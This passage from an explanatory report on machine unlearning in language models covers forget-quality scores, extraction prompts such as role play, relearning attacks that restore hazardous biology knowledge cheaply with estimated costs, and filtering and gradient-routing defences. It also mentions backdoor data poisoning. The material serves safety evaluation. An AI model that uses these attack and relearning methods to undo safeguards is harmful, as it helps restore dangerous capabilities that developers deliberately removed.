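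"As if it had never seen the papers" could refer to the files themselves, to every copy of their contents, or to everything derived from them. The definition allows all three readings, but they lead to different models. A reader is likely to assume that the claim covers everything derived from the papers, even though the developer is likely to prove it only for the files.

### TOFU and its forget-quality score

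TOFU avoids most of these problems because its facts are invented, so there are no copies of them elsewhere. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 authors, each with 20 questions and answers. The experimenter fine-tunes an existing language model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference is the original model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Training it takes little compute because the forget set is used only in fine-tuning. Lanyon and colleagues needed about ten minutes to train a 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU.

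The benchmark's main measure of forgetting, called forget quality, starts from the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, the experimenter takes five wrong answers and a paraphrase of the right one, and computes

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer,

with each probability adjusted for length. One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong ones is romance. A model that has learned about her should give a ratio well below 1.

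The experimenter compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference's using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, which is the forget quality. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. Before any unlearning, a Llama model scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the set of 20 authors. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 scored above 0.05, even with only two authors to forget. Newer methods score above 0.9.

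A high p-value shows only that the test didn't detect a difference, and tests with little data often miss real differences. Two authors provide only 40 questions, and with 40 ratios from each model, the cumulative distributions have to differ by about 30 percentage points somewhere before the p-value drops below 0.05. The test also pools the ratios without regard to which question each came from, so a model could pass even if its ratios on individual questions differed from those of a model that never saw the data.

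Forget quality also depends on which wording of the answers is used to compute it. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn two authors. Forget quality improved by more than fifteen orders of magnitude, though it remained far below a pass. The model could still state, word for word, that one of the authors had a florist for a father and a game developer for a mother. The score had improved because it uses paraphrases of the answers, and it became drastically worse when they used the original wording. On FADE, many of the unlearned models they tested were further from the never-trained model than they had been before unlearning.

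Cho and colleagues found a mismatch in experiments with image generators. Models that had never seen Van Gogh's style, when asked for a picture in that style, produced a consistent wrong one, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds, whatever the training seed. Two unlearning methods scored 98% and 100% on a test of whether a classifier still recognised the forgotten style, but their pictures were inconsistent or had no particular style, and looked little like those from the models that had never seen it.

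### A score of 0.999 and leaked answers

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft Research publicised on 30 November 2026, examines how far forget quality can mislead. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and applied four unlearning methods to two of the dataset's fictional authors. A second language model wrote and rewrote prompts to extract the answers, using eight styles such as role play, appeals to authority and sentences to complete. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

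| Method | Forget quality | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

AltPO penalises the true answer and rewards a plausible alternative. SimNPO had a near-perfect score, but its leak rate was only 12.8 points below that of a model that had forgotten nothing.

These rates need to be compared with how often a never-trained model would leak, which Gupta and colleagues don't report. One of their successful attacks recovered Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, Kuwait City, and another established that he is male. A model that had never read about him could guess both. The scoring model was also lenient. It gave 0.739 to a reply that said his parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. A never-trained model has learned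 from the other 198 authors how such answers sound, so it would probably write similar answers that are confident but wrong. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven.

Some of the leaks can't be lucky guesses. After AltPO, the model still named the French literary prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won. After NPO, it reproduced a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style. So knowledge survived in models with a forget quality of 0.919, but the amount is uncertain. SimNPO removed more than half of the avoidable leakage only if a model that never saw the data would leak on more than about 62% of the prompts, which seems high but is possible with this scoring.

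*Nullify* (2026) reports the missing kind of figure for a different set of attacks. It used about 11,200 prompts and counted the replies that contained the exact words of the answer. Averaged over six types of attack, the original model leaked the answer in 39.1% of cases and a model retrained without the data did so in 9.5%. Some leakage is therefore normal in a model that never saw the data, and an unlearned model that never leaked would differ from the reference. This undercuts the view in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) that a model from which information is truly gone should fail however the question is asked. That paper asked each question in several wordings, with unrelated questions in front, and treated a fact as forgotten only if every reply withheld it. Measured recall rose by up to 43% in unlearned models but also by 31% in the original model, so part of the increase comes from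 allowing more attempts.

The model unlearned with the method that *Nullify* proposes leaked in 9.5% of cases on average, the same as the retrained model, but the two models' rates differed by type of prompt. When the prompt dictated how the reply should begin, the unlearned model leaked in 22.2% of cases and the retrained model in 8.7%. On fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions, the unlearned model leaked in 3.0% of cases and the retrained model in 21.0%. A tester who knew this could tell the two models apart with a modest number of prompts.

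### Skills that came from the forget set

All of these tests measure knowledge of facts in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues argue in a position paper that this is too narrow, because training data also produces derived capabilities, such as the mathematical skill a model gains from a rival's stolen solutions. Suppose such a model solves 70% of new problems and would have solved 55% without the solutions. Its score has to drop to about 55% to match the reference. A drop to 40% would also be a mismatch, because the developer would have damaged skills the model learned legitimately.

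Many developers would dislike this result because it means making a product worse at something harmless. Yoon and colleagues reply that the standard requires it. A method that deliberately keeps a skill gained from the forget set may be useful, but it is not unlearning in their sense.

Yoon and colleagues give data poisoning as a second case. An attacker slips doctored examples into the training data so that a certain phrase will later trigger bad behaviour. The harm comes from the trigger, so it hardly matters whether the model can recite the examples. They cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects.

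Yoon and colleagues' thesis about the word "unlearning" follows from cases like these. Researchers who use the word for different aims tend to reuse one another's benchmarks, and the easiest thing to measure is whether the model fails to give the reference answer, so methods that block answers score well. A model that refuses every question gets the best possible score because its replies share no words with the true answers, although a retrained model would often give a partly correct reply. Yoon and colleagues want anyone who claims unlearning to name a reference model, report the distance to it, and test skills on problems outside the forget set. They also want a test of whether further training restores the lost material more easily than it teaches that material to the reference model.

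The 55% figure comes from a model that was never trained on the stolen solutions. Without such a model, nobody knows how much of the skill came from those solutions, so an outsider can't say how much of it should be removed. The paper doesn't solve this practical problem.

### Is the retrained model the right target?

Yoon and colleagues discuss five opposing views. Two concern the word "unlearning". One is that it naturally covers any attempt to make a model forget, and the other is that adding qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" would be enough. Yoon and colleagues do not object to the wider aims, and they accept qualifiers if each one commits the researcher to a particular kind of evidence. A third view is that it is enough for the model not to answer. They agree where exposure is the only risk, which is roughly the case for non-disclosure in a hosted model.

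The strongest practical objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every deletion request. Yoon and colleagues answer that a goal can be well defined even if it can't be achieved, and that a developer who can't retrain the model without the data should either use a substitute and say so or make a different claim. They suggest retraining only the stage in which the forget set appeared, running the comparison on a smaller model, or using the last copy saved before the model trained on the data.

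The quality of these substitutes depends on when the data entered training. If the stolen solutions entered in a final round of fine-tuning, the copy saved just before that round is close to a model that never saw them, and the developer can repeat the round without them. If virology papers were scattered through pretraining, no such copy exists. The most likely substitute is then a smaller model, which may lack the skill in question because larger models can do things that small ones trained on the same data cannot. For pretraining data, a claim that a large model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the data will therefore usually rest on extrapolation.

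The last objection is that the retrained model may be the wrong thing to imitate. Without the patient's record, it may invent a false diagnosis, or it may give the true one if the newspaper article is still in the data. Yoon and colleagues reply that removing a record's influence was never meant to guarantee that a model would answer accurately or decline to answer, and that anyone who wants those guarantees should ask for them separately.

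That answer suits the company with the stolen solutions, whose complaint is about where the skill came from. It is less satisfactory for the patient. The developer could truthfully tell her that the model matches one that never saw her record, and the model could still reveal her diagnosis to a stranger. The developer would have to meet non-disclosure as well to address her complaint, and the filter it uses to do so would make the system behave differently from a model that never saw her record. The developer can still meet both standards if it applies indistinguishability to the weights and non-disclosure to the service as a whole, but it has to specify this in its removal claim.

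## How hard should it be to teach the capability back?

Anyone who has a model's weights and the virology papers can teach the model what the papers contain, even if it never saw them before. A regulator may therefore care less about what an open-weight model knows at release than about how much work it would take to teach it the rest, which relearning resistance measures.

### The cheapest way back

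To state it exactly, let M be the released model and s the score at which the capability counts as restored. Let A be the set of training methods that fit within a stated budget of data and compute. The relearning cost is

C(M, s) = the lowest cost at which any method in A brings M to score s.

The higher this cost, the more resistant the model is. If no method in A gets the model to s, the cost is higher than the budget. A tester can try only some of the methods, so the lowest cost found is an upper bound on the true cost.

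In this notation, the relearning ratio is C(unlearned model, s) ÷ C(never-trained model, s).

The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an older version called the Anamnesis Index. It counts how many passes through the forget set a model needs to come within a few per cent of the original accuracy. As with the ratio, a value near 1 means an attacker has little head start.

As an invented example, suppose a model scored 70% on a virology test before unlearning and scores 26% afterwards, while a never-trained model scores 38%. The tester sets s at 60% and tries three attacks.

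| Attack | Unlearned model, tokens to reach 60% | Never-trained model, tokens to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Small adjustments at each step | 40 million | 60 million |
| Larger adjustments at each step | 3 million | 30 million |
| Training only a small set of added weights | 5 million | 25 million |

The most efficient attack needs 3 million tokens on the unlearned model and 25 million on the never-trained one, a ratio of 0.12. An attacker who starts from the unlearned model therefore needs 88% fewer tokens. A tester who had tried only the small adjustments would have reported a ratio of 0.67 and made the unlearning look much more effective than it was.

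The target score s should also be well above what a never-trained model gets without any help. If the tester had set s at 40%, the never-trained model would have had only two points to gain and might have needed 0.2 million tokens. The unlearned model, starting from 26%, might have needed a million. The ratio would then be 5, even though the unlearned model still holds most of what it knew.

A ratio above 1 can also mean that the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous material. Some versions regained little accuracy because their general behaviour had collapsed. The RMU version, which had not collapsed, regained 27 percentage points.

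The developer may instead have made the model hard to train without removing the capability. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a method that stretches the weights in a few layers and adds other layers to cancel the effect. The model's outputs stay the same, but ordinary training can take only tiny steps. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo this method, and a broad class of similar ones, by making the model somewhat larger. Even a ratio far above 1 adds little protection if the attacker can download a comparable untreated model.

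### Recovering old facts without reteaching them

A relearning attack trains the model on the material it is supposed to lack. If accuracy rises after training on a hundred virology papers, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned it afresh. The relearning ratio can distinguish the two only if there is a model that was never trained on the material. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to do so without such a model.

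They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but if it had been 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. If Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards, the mutual information between the answer and the final weights has to be zero:

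I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then split the facts at random into T and V, train the model on T, and test it on V. Since T can't teach the model the facts in V, if accuracy on V rises, the model must still have held those facts, and training on T must have undone whatever was hiding them.

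Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Besides the years of events, Deeb and Roger used questions from MMLU and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, and training on wrong answers. Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same training.

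The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on everything the model had learned in pretraining, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions had four options and guessing gets a quarter of them right. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62%, and a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 36%. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the recovery rate would be about 81%.

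Later work builds on this 2024 result, and researchers still use the test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) refines the comparison by using models that score almost the same before the attack. Otherwise, a method that lowered the score less would look more resistant because there would be less to recover.

Deeb and Roger found an exception when they taught a model randomly generated birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the accuracy recoverable, but for the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%, not far from what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result is a reason for caution about TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to teach the model about its invented authors. A method that succeeds on TOFU may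 fail to remove what a model learned from virology papers during pretraining.

The test can also miss hidden knowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might unlock only T. And the test needs facts that are independent of one another, so it doesn't work for skills. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example, since no one can divide it into two independent halves. Troubleshooting a virology experiment has the same problem.

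### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

Unlearning methods might leave so much behind because they train a model to match a poor imitation of a never-trained model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this by giving a model a perfect target to imitate. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the capability to remove. They also trained a never-trained model, which they called the "oracle", on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until their outputs were nearly identical.

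When both models were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. A model can therefore come very close to a model that was never trained on the capability on any test of its outputs, including a distance such as FADE, and still have a relearning ratio well below 1.

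Lee, Foote and colleagues gave the same training to a network that started from random weights. Training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The new network's outputs also came to match the oracle's, and it learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs show. The bilingual model, however, started with its old weights, and copying the oracle changed them just enough to produce the right outputs.

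A developer who had an oracle would release it, so the practical version of the method uses an unlearned model as the teacher. The developer suppresses the capability using little compute, then distils the result into a fresh network. Lee, Foote and colleagues tried this with RMU, with a form of gradient ascent, and with MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly on forgotten text. The distilled students relearned the capability much more slowly than their teachers in every case, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

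A student's resistance to relearning the capability depends on its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher got 62% of addition and subtraction problems right and could still do 6.8% of the multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model and repairs it by distillation. The starting weights of the student are

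θ = (1 − α)·θ_s + αβN,

where θ_s is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from scratch. Higher values of α gave more resistance and took more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data at 60–80% of the compute, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

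A damaged copy may be a less safe student than a fresh network. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how a student that shares its teacher's base parameters can pick up the teacher's traits even from unrelated text. The experiments concern traits such as a preference for an animal, and it is unclear whether technical knowledge can pass this way.

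The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge than for Korean. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and tested it with WMDP. UNDO made the unlearning more resistant in both biology and cybersecurity, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. They attribute these results to distilling on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally pretrained on. A large developer could use much more, and many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run. Nobody has yet shown that UNDO works as well for virology in a large model as it does for Korean in a small one.

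### Confining knowledge while the model learns it

A developer who plans for removal before pretraining can try to stop the knowledge from spreading through the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) does this with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which sets aside a small part of every layer for the material to be removed. In the paper's larger model, that part was one of 32 attention heads (units that relate words to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other units.

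Only the reserved part of the network learns from training text labelled as biology. When the text is labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network has to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of the model's biology knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to be removed. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles (the strict filter). They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model trained on all the articles.

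| Model | Biology tokens needed | Relative to the strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 1.00 |
| SGTM | 92 million | 1.00 |

These are real relearning ratios for the attack Shilov and colleagues used. An attacker would save about six-sevenths of the biology text by starting from the RMU model and none by starting from the SGTM model.

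With the weak filter as the reference, SGTM's ratio is 1.08. The excess over 1 probably reflects the SGTM model's slightly worse performance on general text, equivalent to a loss of about 5% of the training compute, rather than SGTM removing biology better than never teaching it. To account for this difference, Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when general performance matched the SGTM model's. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the SGTM model relearned biology at the same rate as the weakly filtered one.

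SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a 64-million-parameter model and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model read 144 million tokens of this unlabelled text, all of which a filter that missed the same text would also have let through. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. Once labelled Spanish has trained the reserved part, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes the same weights.

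### One model with several switches

SGTM produces one model with the biology and one without it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each subject to every layer. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module and the main network are both active, but only the module learns from all of the text. The main network learns from some of it. After training, the developer can delete any module or keep it for approved users, so one training run with four modules gives 16 versions of the model.

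The developer has to choose how often the main network learns from restricted text. In experiments on children's stories, where story topics stood in for capabilities, letting it learn more often improved general performance but left more of the deleted topic behind. With virology and the other real subjects, Roland and colleagues let it learn from half of the restricted batches. The main network therefore learns some virology by design, and only testing can show how much.

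The results are compute ratios. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. On the children's stories, removed topics had a ratio of 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering. After an attacker fine-tuned the models, these ratios rose to 0.86 and 0.87. A model unlearned with MaxEnt went from 0.84 to 0.98, so it recovered almost all of the capability.

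GRAM also stayed close to filtering on realistic data. Roland and colleagues trained models on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The models came in seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When they removed half of the labels in a 400-million-parameter model, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, much better than filtering's 0.85.

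The attack in these experiments gives the model a fixed amount of retraining and measures how far its score recovers. Relearning resistance measures how much retraining the model needs to reach a fixed score, so the results don't give a relearning ratio. The attacker always had about half a million tokens from each subject, which was about a fifth of the smallest model's training data on that subject but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. The larger models resisted the attack better, partly because the attacker's share of the data shrank as the models grew.

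Anthropic's summary of the research, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, lists other limits. Nobody has tested GRAM on a frontier-scale model or in a production training process, and Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model. The experiments measure how well a model predicts the next token, not whether it can do a real task. A model that predicts virology papers a little worse may still be just as able to find the mistake in a failed protocol. Shilov and colleagues have the same problem, because their models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score. Some dangerous skills may also be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them.

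### What the attacker has

A measure of how hard a capability is to relearn means little unless the developer states how much data and training the attacker is assumed to have. These assumptions differ enormously between papers. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the attacker 40 question-and-answer pairs and 64 training steps, while Shilov and colleagues trained on up to 92 million tokens of biology text. A model could easily pass the smaller test and fail the larger one without either result being wrong.

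The training method matters as much as the amount of training. Part of that method is the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) aims to slow relearning under plain gradient descent. When an attacker used Adam, a much more common optimizer, on an image generator, the treated model was about as easy to retrain as models unlearned in other ways. Rosati and colleagues found that increasing the size of each weight change could cut the number of steps needed to restore hazardous knowledge from hundreds to tens. An attacker can try several settings and keep the best, so a removal claim should rest on the most effective attack settings the tester could find.

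An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to unlearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tried one simple optimizer on TOFU and recovered nothing from any model. The never-trained model learned nothing either, so the attack was too weak to test resistance. Running each attack on a never-trained model catches this mistake.

The same paper found that the strongest attacks used the forgotten examples themselves, while paraphrases and other substitutes recovered far less. Whether an attacker would have those examples depends on the subject. Many virology papers are public, so a claim about dangerous virology should assume that the attacker has them. For private medical records, the attacks that matter use only other data, because someone who already has a patient's record doesn't need to extract it from a model. Deeb and Roger's test works this way, using some of the removed facts to help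 recover the rest.

### Losing the safeguard by accident

People often fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes, and they may restore a capability without trying to. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied this in image classifiers that had unlearned particular examples. Further training on the retained images, with none of the forgotten ones, raised accuracy on the forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100%. This happened with a wide variety of unlearning methods, but not with a model retrained from scratch without those images. Kodama and colleagues saw the same effect in their two-layer networks.

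Something similar happens in language models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning to a version of Qwen3.5, then gave it standard fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. When the unlearning method was RMU, fine-tuning raised the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

Jin and colleagues propose a method called REX, which adds removable parts to models that have already been trained. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. REX adds new experts, trains them on the hazardous material while the old experts train on general text, and then removes the new ones. A light round of RMU removes some of the hazardous knowledge that remains. After the same fine-tuning, the biology score rose only from 32.4%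 to 42.8%.

This comparison doesn't cover fine-tuning by someone who downloads the finished model, which is the case that matters most for an open-weight release. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before fine-tuning and cut them out again afterwards, so those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise have gone elsewhere in the model. A developer can do this during its own later training, but someone who downloads the model doesn't have the removable experts, so the model may regain more of the capability when they fine-tune it.

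### Tokens, steps or money

Researchers often measure relearning in training steps, which are hard to compare because a step can be any size. The RMU model in Shilov and colleagues' experiment recovered in 50 steps of about 260,000 biology tokens each, while *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* used 64 steps of only four short examples each. Tokens are a better unit, although a count of the tokens in the dataset leaves out repetition. An attacker who trains on the same half-million tokens 200 times needs little data but much more compute than a single pass would take.

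A regulator will probably want to know the cost in money, and a good ratio can correspond to a very small sum. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Shilov and colleagues' SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology mixed with as much other text, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A single chip that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 23 minutes, and it would restore the RMU model in just over three. The SGTM model takes seven times as long to restore, but the extra 20 minutes wouldn't deter anyone.

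Larger models cost more to retrain. If a model with 100 billion parameters needed the same number of tokens, retraining it would take about 150 hours on the same chip, or $450 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The number of tokens it would actually need is unknown. The estimate also excludes finding and preparing the virology papers, which could easily cost an attacker more than the computing.

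## Is a model that never saw the data safe?

Even a model with a relearning ratio of 1, which matches the never-trained model, isn't very safe if an attacker can teach the never-trained model virology in an afternoon. Developers who filter hazardous text out of their training data are trying to build a never-trained model, so experiments on filtering are the best evidence of how safe one would be.

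### Filtering a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Their filter had two stages. First, a language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and a plain text search checked every training document for them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without being flagged. A small classifier then identified which of the flagged documents were really about the hazardous subject. It used less than 1% as much compute as training.

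For the main part of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and dropped everything the search had flagged. They made two versions of the filtered model, and in one they used the classifier to let harmless documents back in for the last 50 billion tokens.

They also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A model can therefore score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second format, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance in this format, and their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

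O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's collection of papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text.

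The whole attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good data to be the attacker's main difficulty, and cite what WMDP cost to make. That difficulty is a weak defence where the papers are public, but a stronger one for practical know-how that nobody has published.

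Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results differ because knowledge is a more precise target. To recite a protocol, a model must have seen it or be able to work it out, whereas rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact.

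### Giving the model the paper

An attacker can also skip the training and paste a relevant paper into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous collection, had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each, and asked the questions with and without the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as the unfiltered model did, so they could still use biology that the filter had kept out of their training.

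Adding circuit breaking to filtering made models less likely to answer correctly, even when the answer was in the prompt. But every combination of defences failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately used easy questions that a non-expert could answer at once from the abstract. The experiment therefore shows that filtered models can understand a short technical text, but not that they can turn a paper into a working procedure. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can find the paper could read it without the model. That is true of one clear abstract, but a novice with forty papers and a failed experiment might need a lot of help, which a more capable model could probably give.

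Filtering virology papers out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using one that a user supplies. A standard that requires a model to match the filtered one has the same limit, because a matching model must also be able to use the supplied paper. If the developer adds circuit breaking to prevent this, the model no longer matches the filtered one.

The same ability can be useful on a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dual-use material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for approved users.

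### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, with biology as the neighbouring subject to keep, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Only about 23% of their training documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents that their classifier marked as medical, only about half of the tokens were medical. A document filter therefore misses medical phrases in ordinary pages and removes a lot of non-medical text.

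The stronger of the two filtering methods replaces each medical token with a placeholder and does not train the model to predict it. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. With both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size increased.

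On questions from medical entrance and licensing exams, the largest filtered models scored around chance. In free text they often gave wrong answers in good English. A model trained with the weaker kind of token filtering explained that bullying, peer pressure and social media cause botulism. That answer wouldn't help someone who wanted to poison people, but it could mislead a worried parent. A model doesn't refuse questions just because it lacks the knowledge to answer them, so the developer still has to train it to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that after the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.

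Marosi and Antal (2026) report in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that adversarial fine-tuning brought filtered models up to the unfiltered level with less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens. If the 1.8-billion-parameter model had the usual 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, that is fewer than 73 million tokens. A larger filtered model is further behind an unfiltered one of the same size, but it needs a smaller share of its pretraining tokens to catch up.

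### Chess models with no training in escaping check

Marosi and Antal explain how both trends can hold, and their clearest experiments use chess. A player whose king is under attack, or in check, has to move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. Marosi and Antal trained models to predict the next move in recorded online games but excluded replies to check from the training loss. The replies stayed in the models' input, but wrong predictions of them did not change the weights. This procedure, called target thinning, can remove all or any fraction of a skill's training signal.

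A 64-million-parameter chess model that got no training signal from replies to check put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for an ordinary model. But the model without that signal had still learned most of what makes a good reply. When only legal replies were considered, its top choice matched the human's move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the ordinary model and 30% for random choice.

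The training data for these models included replies to check, so they weren't strictly never-trained models. Marosi and Antal therefore trained others only on games in which no check occurs, about 9% of all games. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the human's move first among the legal moves in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for ordinary models. Even with every example of the skill removed from their training data, the models had most of the judgement it requires, because they could learn how pieces move and which moves are good from the remaining games.

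Marosi and Antal then put the replies back into the training loss and counted the tokens each target-thinned model needed before it put 60% of its probability on legal replies. Starting from the best checkpoint of each training run, the models needed 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a new model of the same size needs. One 64-million-parameter model needed about 270,000 tokens, or roughly two training steps, compared with 110 million tokens for a new model.

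Those figures exclude a 50-step warm-up, which Marosi and Antal ran without any of the withheld replies because the saved checkpoints lacked the running statistics that the optimizer uses. Including it raises the figures to 3.1–7.5%. The higher range is a fairer measure of computing, but the lower one is closer to the amount of restricted data an attacker would need, since the warm-up uses only ordinary games.

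A trained model might learn any new rule quickly. To test this, Marosi and Antal invented a false rule by shuffling the names of the moves, so that the model had to learn to name a different move in place of each correct one. New models needed about the same number of tokens for both rules, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many for the false rule as for the true one. Some of the speedup was general, because even for the false rule one small model needed only about a tenth as many tokens as a new model. The rest came from what the model already understood about chess.

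The gains were narrow, however. Training on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block, raised the probability of legal moves in new positions of that kind from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability of legal moves fell from 39% to 35%. An attacker may therefore need examples of every part of a skill, even if only a few of each.

### Better models need fewer examples

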